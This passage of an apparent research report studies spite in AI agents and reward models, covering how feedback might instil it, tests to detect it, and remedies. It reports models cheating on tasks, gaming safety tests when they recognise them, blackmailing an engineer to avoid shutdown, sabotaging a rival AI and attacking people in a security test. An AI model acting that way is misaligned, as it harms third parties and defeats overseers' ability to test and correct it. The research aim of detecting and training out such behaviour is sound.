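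Reward models may learn to favor revenge especially easily from this kind of feedback, because raters who would never harm an innocent person may still enjoy seeing a bully humiliated. Disputes between groups carry a similar risk, because raters may tolerate more harm to political opponents and other ethnic groups, as players in money-burning experiments do.

Raters may also choose a harmful reply for reasons unrelated to harm. They compare whole replies, and the harsher one may be funnier, more confident or more loyal to the user. The reward model can learn which of these qualities raters liked only from other comparisons. If harshness and loyalty usually appear together in the data, it may reward both.

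In negotiations, a mistaken belief could lead a rater to make the same choices as a spiteful one. Suppose one reply proposes a deal worth 6 to the user and 6 to the other side, and another proposes one worth 5 to the user and 2 to the other side. A rater who wants only to help the user should choose the first. But a rater who assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss may see the other side's 6 as a sign that the user gave too much away, and choose the second. A linearly spiteful rater with s above 1/4 would also choose the second.

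The reward model is trained only on the choice, which is the same whether the rater is mistaken or spiteful. It could learn to score the other side's gains as bad in themselves and pass this on to the language model. Because negotiators often make this mistake, this route is more plausible than one that requires most raters to be malicious. How often it affects real feedback is unknown.

### Social bias in reward models

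Evidence on stereotypes shows that reward models can acquire social preferences their developers probably didn't intend. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models, including some language models trained directly on preferences, and examined five leading reward models in detail. In one test, each model scored a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same short text.

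One widely used model, Skywork-8B, chose the stereotype in about 51% of cases overall because opposite tendencies in different categories mostly cancelled out. It chose the stereotype in about 64% of cases involving gender and 58% involving professions, but in only 43% involving race and 40% involving religion. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse.

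Spite could be hidden in the same way if a reward model favoured harming one kind of rival and helping another, and so appeared neutral on average. A high rank on a standard benchmark wouldn't rule this out either. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that higher-ranked models were better at avoiding stereotypes about race and religion, but not about gender.

It is less clear that human feedback caused these biases. A reward model usually starts as a language model, which has already absorbed many stereotypes from its training text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the family of the starting model predicted stereotype avoidance better than benchmark rank did. A second test compared male and female versions of the same sentence. One leading model clearly favoured the male version, and two favoured the female one. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that this bias mostly varies from one training run to another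 and isn't a systematic property of the preference data. Finding spite in a reward model would therefore not show that the spite came from raters.

The results also depended on the format of the test. InternLM2-7B avoided stereotypes overall, but preferred them when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text. Without the instruction, it ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of cases. A reward model that gives malicious replies low scores could similarly be reacting to hostile words rather than the harm they describe.

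Other tests in the study are mildly reassuring. The five leading models preferred actions that follow social norms over ones that violate them in 88% to 95% of cases, without being given the norm. They also preferred safe replies over unsafe ones in 84% to 92% of cases, although discrimination was the weakest category for four of the five. But these tests don't include a choice between helping a user and harming the user's rival, so they are only indirect evidence about spite.

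Ramamoorthy and colleagues looked for envy in finished language models. Their results combine the effects of the original training text, human feedback and the prompt, so they can't show what a reward model learned.

### How far a learned preference for harm spreads

If a reward model did learn to favour harm in one kind of conversation, the preference could spread to others. Puri and Prakash (2026) tested this with two leading reward models in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They gave each model 1,000 pairs of replies about either medicine or finance, with the harmful reply always marked as better. They then tested the models on about 800 new pairs covering eight kinds of advice.

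Before this training, the reward model based on Llama, a family of language models from Meta, never preferred the harmful reply. It did so in 88% of the test pairs after training on medical advice and in at least 95% after training on financial advice. For relationship advice, which neither training set included, the figures were 55% after the medical training and 90% after the financial training. A control model trained to prefer politer medical advice chose the harmful reply in fewer than 10% of pairs, so additional training alone doesn't explain the change.

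Reward models were more easily corrupted than language models. Puri and Prakash trained the underlying Llama model directly on the same comparisons, and its preference for harmful replies rose from 25% to between 67% and 71%. The reward model's score on a standard benchmark fell by only about 5 points and was still higher than the score of the other, unmodified reward model, so a developer who relied on the benchmark could easily miss the problem.

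These results show that narrow training can have broad effects, but the training didn't teach spite. The harmful advice hurt the person who asked for it, and none of the training pairs rewarded a rival's loss. The labels were also unanimous, whereas ordinary raters would disagree and mix a few harmful choices with many helpful ones. Puri and Prakash didn't test how many harmful labels would produce the effect when most of the data is benign.

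The preference for harmful replies also spread unevenly. On a set of open-ended questions, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful reply in only 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. The rates were highest for a question about the user's husband, at 69% and 90%, and near zero for a question about historical figures.

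## How to test an agent or a reward model for spite

A good test of spite lets an agent give up some of its own reward to harm someone, and removes every reason to do so other than spite. Most existing tests of language models leave in other reasons, such as retaliation or winning a contest that the prompt describes.

### Offering harm that gains nothing

The basic test, suggested earlier for trained agents, lets the agent give up 1 point to remove 4 from a passive party that it will never meet again. A selfish agent refuses because it gains nothing. An agent that harms others only when they attack, or when it expects them to attack, also refuses. Staněk and colleagues kept their passive partners passive by using people from a different session.

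They also had the students complete another experiment first, to make them less likely to burn money just because the experimenters seemed to expect it. Tests of language models need the same precaution. If the harmful offer is the only interesting thing in the prompt, a model may accept it because the prompt seems to call for it.

An agent might harm someone to look tough to others, or hold back to look kind, so neither the other party nor any bystanders should be able to find out who caused the loss. Testers will still read the transcript, but they can avoid mentioning an observer and compare the results with a version that does mention one.

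A test for spite should let the agent harm another only by giving up something it is working for. Points will do for an agent trained to earn them, but a language model has no use for them. It could instead give up part of the computing time it needs to finish a user's task.

Varying how many points an agent must give up to harm another player shows how strong its spite is. A linearly spiteful agent that will give up at most 1.2 points to remove 4 from the other player has an s of 0.3. Letting the agent harm the other player without giving up any points would detect weaker spite, but selfish agents might also choose to do harm in that case.

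The agent should also be able to give up the same number of points to help the other party or to take an action that does nothing. Choosing the action that does nothing reveals confusion. Testers then repeat the offers with the agent ahead, tied and behind. The table shows what an agent with each motive would do if the motive were strong enough to outweigh the lost points. The "separate good" is something the other party owns that doesn't count towards either side's points.

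| Motive | Harms when ahead | Harms when tied | Harms when behind | Destroys a separate good | Pays for the useless action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | No | No | No | No | No |
| Spite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gap-seeking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank-seeking | No | Yes | Only if it catches up | No | No |
| Envy or inequality aversion | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Negative reciprocity | No | No | No | No | No |
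| Confusion | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Self-interested and negatively reciprocal agents behave the same way in this test. To separate them, testers can add a version in which the other party took points from the agent earlier but can no longer act. Only the reciprocal agent will start accepting a loss to harm the other party.

### Separating spite from gap-seeking

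A spiteful agent with s below 1 and a gap-seeker make the same choices when only points are at stake, but they can choose differently when something else is at stake too. Suppose the other party has an archive of photographs that it would give up 4 points to keep, and the agent can give up 1 point to delete it. A spiteful agent deletes the archive if s is above 1/4. A gap-seeker refuses, because it would lose a point while the other party's points stayed the same.

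This test works only if the agent compares points. A gap-seeker that compares how well off the two sides are overall would include the archive in that comparison, so it would delete the archive too.

A second test avoids this problem by measuring how much the agent values its own points. Under the gap-seeking formula, x + g(x − y), a point is worth 1 to an agent when it is alone and 1 + g when another party is present. Under linear spite, it is worth 1 in both cases. So if a gap-seeker with g = 1/3 would wait up to three minutes for a point when alone, it would wait up to four with another party present, while a spiteful agent would wait up to three minutes either way. The agent should be ahead in this test, because an envious agent that is behind also places extra value on its own points.

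### Allowing for mistakes

Real agents choose inconsistently, so none of these patterns will appear cleanly. A common solution is to assume that an agent is more likely to accept an offer the more it gains from it. If an offer costs c and removes h from the other party, a linearly spiteful agent accepts with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(c − s·h)))

λ is the agent's precision. At λ = 0 it chooses at random, and at high values it almost always takes the better option.

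λ is easy to estimate from the useless action because h is zero there. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point for the useless action in 12% of trials and gives up 1 point to remove 4 in 40% of trials. The first rate gives λ = ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, and the second then gives s ≈ 0.2. This agent is spiteful, even though it refuses the harmful offer in most trials. A selfish agent with the same λ would accept both offers 12% of the time, so a 12% rate of harm alone would not be evidence of spite.

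Some mistakes don't depend on the stakes. An agent that picks at random in a tenth of trials will accept about 5% of offers no matter how expensive they are, so you can estimate how often it picks at random from its acceptance rate at very high prices.

Abels and colleagues use a fuller version of this approach to estimate what language models value. Their utility function is

U = (1/10)·[m·((1 − a)·x + a·y) − q·|x − y| + v·E]

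Here m is the weight on money, and a is the share of that weight given to the other player's payoff. A positive q means the model favors a smaller gap between the payoffs, and a negative q means it favors a larger one, whoever is ahead. E is an environmental outcome with weight v. Doubling every weight and halving the precision would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so m, v and the absolute value of q must add up to 1.

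They estimate these weights together with five features of how the model decides: its precision, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, its tendency to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses at random.

The data came from three open-weight models playing three games, each lasting one to five rounds. In the public-goods game, contributing costs the contributor but benefits the pair. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose tokens if they contribute too little between them. In the common-pool game, taking too much from a shared resource lowers its returns and can destroy it. Each game had 500 scenarios with different starting gaps and returns, so that different motives would favour different actions. The other player was a script, and the prompt disclosed its rule. This helps in a test of spite because the model does not have to guess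 whether it is about to be attacked.

To check the method, Abels and colleagues gave the models written descriptions of 23 sets of priorities and compared the estimates with those descriptions. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. The estimates clearly reflected extreme priorities, but not moderate ones. Intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 produced almost the same average estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. An instruction to care only about the environment produced an estimated weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

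These gaps could mean that the method is inaccurate or that the models didn't follow their instructions. Testing the method on simulated agents with known preferences and error rates would help show which, and anyone estimating s should start with that test.

The formula also can't describe a spiteful agent. The weight on the other player's payoff is m·a − q when the model is behind and m·a + q when it is ahead. These weights add up to 2·m·a, so they can't both be negative, because a lies between 0 and 1. When the models had no assigned priorities, the estimates of a in all three games were close to zero, the lowest value allowed, so mild spite could have been mistaken for selfishness. The check didn't cover spite either, because none of the 23 descriptions asked a model to want others to have less.

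Allowing negative values of a would fix this. At a = −1/3, the money term becomes x + (1/3)(x − y), which is gap-seeking with g = 1/3 or, equivalently, spite with s = 1/4.

### Matched replies for reward models

A reward model only scores replies and has no points of its own to give up. A test for spite therefore has to compare its scores for two replies that match in tone, length and helpfulness but differ in whether a third party loses.

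Suppose a user of a half-empty shared studio asks how to cancel next month's bookings. The prompt adds that another tenant, Sam, still needs the studio. The two replies are:

- "Select your bookings and Sam's, then press Cancel. The change takes effect on Friday."
- "Select your bookings, not Sam's, then press Cancel. The change takes effect on Friday."

Both replies solve the user's problem, and the user gains nothing from Sam's loss because there is plenty of space. But the first reply also does something the user didn't ask for, and a reward model may mark it down for that alone. To control for this, we can add a mirrored pair in which the user asks how to renew bookings and the replies contain "Renew" instead of "Cancel". Renewal is free and Sam wants it too, so including Sam now helps Sam.

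| Preferred reply for cancelling | Preferred reply for renewing | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Sam out | Includes Sam | The model favours Sam's interests |
| Leaves Sam out | Leaves Sam out | It favours doing only what the user asked |
| Includes Sam | Includes Sam | It favours doing more than the user asked |
| Includes Sam | Leaves Sam out | It favours Sam's loss, as a spiteful model would |

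The scores can reveal weaker tendencies. Suppose including Sam lowers the score by 1.5 for renewing but only 0.9 for cancelling. The reward model gives a higher score to leaving Sam out in both cases, but the penalty for including Sam is 0.6 smaller when doing so causes harm. This would be a sign of mild spite alongside a stronger preference for sticking to the request.

Testers can make the harmful reply worse for the user, for example by charging the user a fee for the extra cancellations. If the reward model still prefers that reply, it is putting harm to Sam ahead of the user's interests.

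The next step is to vary who Sam is and what Sam has done. Sam could be a stranger, a business rival or the user's landlord, with more or fewer bookings than the user. In one version Sam has done nothing wrong, in another Sam deleted the user's bookings last month, and in a third the prompt leaves this open. Spite should appear even when Sam is innocent, but negative reciprocity should appear only when Sam is guilty. If the scores in the open version resemble those in the guilty version, the reward model has probably learned to assume wrongdoing when the prompt doesn't specify it.

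Testers can compare raw score gaps across these versions within one reward model, but not between reward models, because each has its own scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that switching a sentence between male and female versions moved the score by about 27 points on average in one model and by 0.002 in another, mostly because the scales differ. To compare models, they take the share of pairs in which each model scores a given side higher and convert it to log-odds, which discards the size of each gap.

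The test needs hundreds of pairs for each kind of target, because the score on a single pair might depend on a word like "Cancel". With only 78 pairs about religion, Ghazaryan and Dönmez couldn't distinguish the preferences of four of their five main models from zero. The pairs also need careful matching. In 34 of their 240 pairs comparing gender-neutral sentences with female ones, the neutral version also had "were" instead of "was", and the models scored those pairs differently from the rest.

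### Wording and recognition of tests

How a test presents a choice can affect the result more than the choice itself does. On one set of everyday moral judgements, a leading reward model picked the acceptable action in 39% of pairs with the researchers' standard prompt and in 99.6% with a prompt that spelled out the task. A spite test should use several wordings and present the same outcomes both as a choice to destroy something and as a choice not to give it. Abels and colleagues used one wording for each game and each set of priorities, so they don't know how much their estimates depend on the wording.

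Language models can also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming a purpose for the test did. The right purpose and a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

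This suggests that hiding a spite test's purpose matters more than hiding that it is a test. A model might harm the other party if the test appears to measure competitiveness, or avoid harm if it appears to measure kindness, regardless of how it would behave in ordinary use.

One small experiment fits this account. In peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The line reveals part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it is a test. The author calls the results very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

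Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

Testers can place the harmful offer inside an ordinary task, without mentioning spite, fairness or cooperation. They can then repeat the offer with different stated purposes. If the rate of harm changes with the stated purpose, the test measures how the model interprets the situation more than it measures a stable preference.

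Harm in a test is still stronger evidence than its absence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an AI agent attacked real people during a security test. It recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is simulated. If a model avoids harm because it has recognised the test, we learn little about what it would do elsewhere.

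### Rare triggers and ambiguous goals

A test that finds no spite is evidence only about situations like the ones tested. If an agent harms no one in 300 independent trials, its true rate of harm in such situations is probably below 1%. But if it turns spiteful only in response to a cue that appears in one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 90% chance of missing the cue. Testing targets and provocations that seem likely to trigger spite is more efficient than adding random prompts, but it finds only the triggers that testers think of.

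Even consistent harm can have several explanations. An agent that gives up resources to delete the other party's archive might want the other party to lose it. Or it might have learned during competitive training to delete rivals' files, or believe that its user wants the storage cleared. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't uniquely separate preferences from errors in decision-making.

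Varying the form of the harm helps distinguish spite from habit. An agent with a habit of deleting files should stop when the harm means withholding a message or delaying a delivery, while a spiteful agent should continue. An agent that treats every encounter as a contest might also continue, so testers should include parties that have no score and no goal in common with the agent.

### Evidence from inside the model

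Asking a model why it chose to harm someone, or reading the reasoning it writes before choosing, may help separate these explanations. But this evidence may be getting less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes from tests of unreleased models that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

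Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored how strongly those states connected awareness of the test to the model's actions. The judge found a link to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic did not report how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

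Researchers could use the same approach to look for the motive behind a harmful choice. If the model is spiteful, its decision should depend on an internal representation of the other party's loss. If it is seeking a lead, the decision should depend instead on the difference in scores, and if it is retaliating, on what the other party did earlier. For a reward model, researchers could also compare internal states before and after training on human feedback, to see whether a preference for harm came from that feedback or from the original language model.

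A correlation between an internal state and a choice doesn't show that one causes the other. Intervening on the state would give stronger evidence. Researchers could suppress the agent's representation of the other party's loss, then check whether the agent stops giving up its own payoff to harm the other party but still chooses sensibly between payoffs of its own. If it kept giving up payoff to cause harm, either spite was not the motive or the researchers had suppressed the wrong representation.

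## Ways to discount or train out spiteful preferences

An AI system that learns people's preferences will sometimes learn spiteful ones, such as wanting someone else to lose. Its designers can make the system ignore these preferences when it decides what to do. They can also try to keep the system from becoming spiteful itself. Philosophers were debating which preferences deserve weight long before the question came up for AI.

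### Which preferences should count

Suppose 100 people dislike the same person, and each would gain 0.1 units of well-being from an act that reduces the victim's well-being by 8 units. The gains add up to 10, so a system that maximises total well-being should carry out the act. Halving the weight of the gains reduces them to 5, which protects the victim unless the crowd grows past 160. Only a weight of zero protects the victim however large the crowd is.

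The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued for giving spiteful preferences zero weight. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He reasons that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. Spiteful people still belong to the moral community, and their other interests count in full, but their hostile wishes have "no claim for a hearing". In the example, only the victim's loss of 8 would count.

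In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes personal preferences, which concern what a person gets to have or do, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. He objects to counting any external preferences, even generous ones, because they let some people count more than once. Suppose Ann would gain 5 from the last place on a course and Ben would gain 6. If Ann also has 20 friends who would each gain 0.1 from seeing her succeed, her total rises to 7 and she gets the place because she is popular. Under Dworkin's rule, Ben would get it. Harsanyi later adopted this broader exclusion.

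Both rules filter preferences before adding them up. Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) contrasts this with filtering outcomes, as a legal right does when it forbids certain acts however many people want them. The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a new road would benefit 100 people by 0.1 each and harm one homeowner by 8. These are the same numbers as before, but many people would accept the road, at least with compensation. A right strong enough to protect the disliked person might also block the road, whereas a filter on preferences can treat the two cases differently because the gains come from different sources.

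Goodin also points out that people filter their own preferences when they have to defend them in public, since few will openly give malice as a reason. A system that learns from private ratings or clicks is learning from preferences that haven't been filtered this way.

Stuart Russell applies Harsanyi's argument to AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would discover some people's wish to see others suffer, and Russell suggests giving that wish no weight. Pride and envy are harder. Let a and b be Alice's and Bob's own well-being, C how much Alice cares about Bob, E her envy and P her pride. Russell writes her overall satisfaction as

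a + C·b − E(b − a) + P(a − b) = (1 + E + P)·a + (C − E − P)·b

If Alice's envy and pride together (E + P) outweigh how much she cares about Bob (C), she is better off when Bob is worse off, just as if she were malicious. The same algebra makes gap-seeking and spite indistinguishable in people's choices. Russell is more hesitant to ignore pride and envy than to ignore sadism, because those two motives are part of so much of ordinary life.

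The designer has to remove the whole comparison from the formula, including the part that increases the weight on Alice's own well-being. Suppose C is 0 and E + P is 0.5. If the designer deletes only the hostile term, −0.5·b, then 1.5·a remains, so Alice's well-being counts 1.5 times as much as that of someone who never compares. A machine dividing money between the two would favour Alice for being envious.

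### Objections to excluding envy and malice

Envy can be a response to injustice. A woman whose employer pays men more for the same work may resent her colleague's salary, and her resentment would fall under Harsanyi's list of preferences to exclude. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), separates resentment from envy because a resentful person can point to a wrong. A defender of the exclusion can reply that her missing pay already counts as a loss to her, so there is no need to also count any wish that her colleague earned less. In practice, this reply works only if somebody has noticed the unfair pay.

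A system that learns from people's choices may have no evidence except their envy, so it should treat that envy as a reason to check the facts before discounting it.

Another objection is that losing one's position is a real loss. A family priced out of a good school loses something personal in Dworkin's sense, so its loss still counts when external preferences are excluded. Pure distress at a neighbour's success is harder to handle. It hurts as much as other distress, but if it counts in full, every promotion harms the people who didn't get one. One compromise is to count the distress when choosing how to help the person who feels it, but never as a reason to take something from the neighbour. An employer's AI system could then cite employees' distress when advising against publishing a salary ranking, but not when advising on whether to give someone a raise.

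The most serious objection for AI seems to be that somebody also has to decide what counts as malice. People want fraudsters jailed, rival parties defeated and abusive firms bankrupted. A developer who classed all these wishes as malice would silence legitimate demands. Dworkin's rule avoids judging motives, but he admits that personal and external preferences are often mixed. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own surroundings, yet it depends on contempt for other people. Dworkin concludes that voting can't separate the two kinds of preference, so people need rights.

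A narrow rule for excluding spiteful preferences would limit the developer's discretion. The system could check whether someone would still want the other person's loss if they could get everything else they wanted without it. Someone who wants a fraudster jailed to protect future victims would accept another way of protecting them, while someone who wants the fraudster to suffer would not. Limits on severe harm to third parties could cover cases that the system misjudges. But people often can't say which of their motives matters, and this can be especially unclear when they want revenge.

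### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Excluding spite from a calculation doesn't stop a system from becoming spiteful during training. Macé and colleagues propose several ways to prevent this but don't test any of them. Other researchers have tried some of the same techniques for different purposes.

| Remedy | Status |
|---|---|
| Score agents on their own results | Tested in prompts, not as a training method against spite |
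| Replace zero-sum tasks | Proposed only |
| Reward benefit to others | Tested for cooperation, not for removing spite |
| Instruct raters | Proposed only |
| Filter or reweight feedback | Filtering tested on other misbehaviour |
| Search for spite and penalise it | Both steps tested on other problems |

### Changing what agents earn

When agents are scored relative to each other, each one gains from the others' losses, so the obvious remedy is to score each agent on its own results. Suppose an agent can either work, which earns it 3 points, or sabotage a rival, which earns it 1 point and lowers the rival's result by 4. Sabotage adds 5 points to the agent's lead and work adds only 3, so an agent scored on its lead does better by sabotaging. An agent scored on its own result does better by working, because it earns 3 points instead of 1.

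The closest evidence comes from Kanchi's software-release simulation, where agents rarely sabotaged each other unless the prompt promised a relative reward. The effect of training on each score is unknown. Agents scored on their own results can still sometimes gain by harming others. The agents that fought over apples, for example, shot each other even though they had no relative objective.

Developers often compare agents because they lack a good absolute measure. Essays are hard to score out of 100, for example, but a judge can usually say which of two is better. Such comparisons are safe if neither agent can affect the other's work. If two agents write essays on separate systems and the developer rewards the better one, neither gains from wanting the other to fail unless it can still interfere. Separating agents is easy for essays or mathematics but impossible for negotiation, where they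 have to interact.

Mixing the two kinds of scoring may not be enough. Suppose a share p of training tasks reward the agent's lead and the rest reward its own result. In every task, the agent can pay c to remove h from a rival. If it learns a single habit for all of them, harming the rival gains it

p(h − c) − (1 − p)c = p·h − c

on average. This is what harm is worth to a linearly spiteful agent with s = p. If harm costs 1 and removes 4, it pays whenever more than a quarter of the tasks are relative. An agent that can tell the tasks apart would do better by harming rivals only in the relative ones, and that habit may be less likely to spread.

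Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing zero-sum games, which never penalise spite, with tasks that teach the same skills without favouring it. For example, in a negotiation where each side keeps the value of its deal, a spiteful player turns down good deals and earns less. They also suggest removing games like Chicken, in which a reputation for spite makes opponents back down.

This remedy could considerably limit models' reasoning, since SPIRAL and GAMESMITH improved it through zero-sum games. No one seems to have tested whether games with shared gains would improve it as much. Macé and colleagues make an exception for debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Debate has to be competitive so that each side is motivated to expose the other's errors.

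A third option is to reward agents for benefiting others. If training rewards x − y, where x is the agent's payoff and y is the other agent's, adding 1·y cancels the hostile part and leaves x. When the training reward is less simple, the designer doesn't know how much spite to cancel. Suppose training favours a spite weight of s = 0.25 and the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for each unit another agent gains. The resulting agent puts a weight of +0.25 on others' gains. When negotiating for a user, it would give up a dollar of the user's money whenever the other side gained more than four dollars, and the user would have reason to object.

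Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents and Wang and colleagues' evolved reward networks show that rewards of this general kind can improve cooperation, but none of those agents started out spiteful. Rewarding AI agents for helping each other could also encourage them to cover for each other when one has to check another's work, so it matters whom they are rewarded for helping.

### Changing the feedback

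Developers could instruct raters to count a bystander's loss against a reply unless it prevents a greater harm. Macé and colleagues make a similar suggestion for people who write examples for a model to imitate. The instructions don't need to persuade every rater, because training exaggerates the majority view. If 53% of raters favour a vengeful reply, persuading 5% of all raters to switch would lower that share to 48%, and training would then discourage the reply instead of encouraging it. Prompts should also make clear whether the other person did anything wrong, so that raters don't have to guess.

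Raters given overly cautious instructions might penalize advice that users need. For example, a rater told to avoid harming third parties might mark down a reply that suggests small claims court to someone cheated by a builder. Users who rate replies during their own disputes also wouldn't receive these instructions.

Developers can instead filter the ratings afterwards. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose a reply that harms a rival for no reason, and a filter removes half of those choices. That leaves 30 choices for the harmful reply and 40 for the other. With the penalty strength of β = 0.1 used earlier, the odds of the harmful reply would fall about 18-fold instead of rising 58-fold. But if 80 of the 100 choose the harmful reply, the same filter leaves 40 against 20, and the odds rise about 1,000-fold. The filter would have to remove more than three quarters of those 80 choices to make the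 odds fall. Giving the harmful choices less weight works the same way.

How well filtering training data works depends on how accurately the filter scores the examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) selected training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used to score Claude's replies. This reduced misbehaviour less than selecting examples with a language model that checked what the assistant had done. The researchers think the preference model's scores were a poor guide to how to behave in those situations. A reward model that had learned spite from raters would make a bad filter for the same reason.

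Removing too much could also backfire. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour they studied mostly to gaps in safety training, which left Claude to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text. If developers deleted every conversation about a feud, the model might fall back on the many revenge stories in that text. Replacing bad replies about conflicts with good ones seems better than deleting the topic.

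### Searching for spite and penalising it

Some spite may appear only in situations that ordinary training never reaches. Macé and colleagues point to belief systems that condemn sinners to eternal torment, a punishment that goes far beyond what deterrence requires and would have been hard to predict from evolutionary pressures. They propose searching for prompts or situations that lead an agent into conflict, then penalising spiteful responses. If trained agents always cooperate, for instance, the search can include a staged betrayal to test how severely they retaliate.

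An attacker whose only goal is to make the agent look bad may find situations where every choice is harmful. One method from Lauffer and colleagues suggests a way to avoid this. It searches for partners with whom the target agent does badly but a second agent does well, which rules out partners that are impossible to work with. A search for spite could likewise look for situations where the target harms someone but a comparison model finishes the same task without doing so. This use is speculative, because Lauffer and colleagues tested their methods on coordination games.

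The larger problem is that the agent may still value harm after the penalty, having learned only to avoid it in situations that resemble the ones the search found.

### Would training on spite tests remove spite?

Kutasov and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence, although they didn't study spite. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in tests that used fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained it on scenarios much like the tests, some of which gave the assistant a chance to sabotage a competing AI's work.

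Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on new transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%. But training on data so similar to the test didn't improve the models' results on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour.

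Training worked better with a very different set of data, conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice but never had to make the choice itself. This set had about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like scenarios, yet it matched the improvement on the test and produced the best overall result on the audit. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

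By analogy, training a model on money-burning offers would probably just teach it to turn them down. Its score would improve, but the test would no longer measure spite well. A closer match to the successful data would be conversations in which users ask how to deal with an ex-partner, a rival or a cheating colleague, and the reply explains why some responses are fair and others needlessly cruel. Nobody has reported trying this against spite.

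*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gives more reason for optimism about training against tests. In the study, AI agents invented training methods for ten problems, including deception, power seeking and social bias. A method scored zero unless it improved all of its three to five benchmarks. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. Methods chosen for further testing did better than no training in almost all open-ended audits, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

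When the agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. This fits the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose test-like scenarios all had much the same structure. A developer could therefore train on several different kinds of tests for spite, such as offers to harm a passive party, negotiations and advice about rivals, and hold out another kind. If the model improved on the held-out kind, that would be some evidence that the trait itself had weakened. But Chen and colleagues trained mostly small models and used benchmarks for problems that researchers already understood well, whereas spite has no established benchmarks.

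Results with larger models are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may not be able to tell from a model's written reasoning whether its motives have changed along with its choices.

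Researchers also disagree about whether teaching a model through documents can help. Kutasov and colleagues cut models' rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training them on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values depending on which documents they were trained on first. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that models trained on documents about aligned AIs scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests as models trained on documents about misaligned ones. The documents and models differed, so these results don't directly contradict, but a developer can't count on stories about forgiving AIs to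 remove spite.

These methods would help little if the rest of training kept rewarding harm. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in tasks that encourage it. An agent that keeps getting higher rewards for hurting rivals could easily relearn what a few million words of good advice had discouraged. Developers should therefore remove the reward for harm first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use it to find out whether relative scoring, human feedback or something else caused spite.

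The best time to act depends on how models form goals. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. In the first, early motives become lasting goals, so developers would need to prevent spite early and be able to predict which motives survive. In the second, the path of training matters little, and the final goals depend on the training objective and on which kinds of goals are easiest for networks to learn. Changing the objective could still help, but preventing spite early would not. Macé and colleagues don't know which possibility is closer to the truth.

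### Deterring others without valuing their loss

The main objection to all of these remedies is that others can exploit an agent that is unwilling to do harm, as a proposer in the ultimatum game can exploit a responder known to accept any offer.

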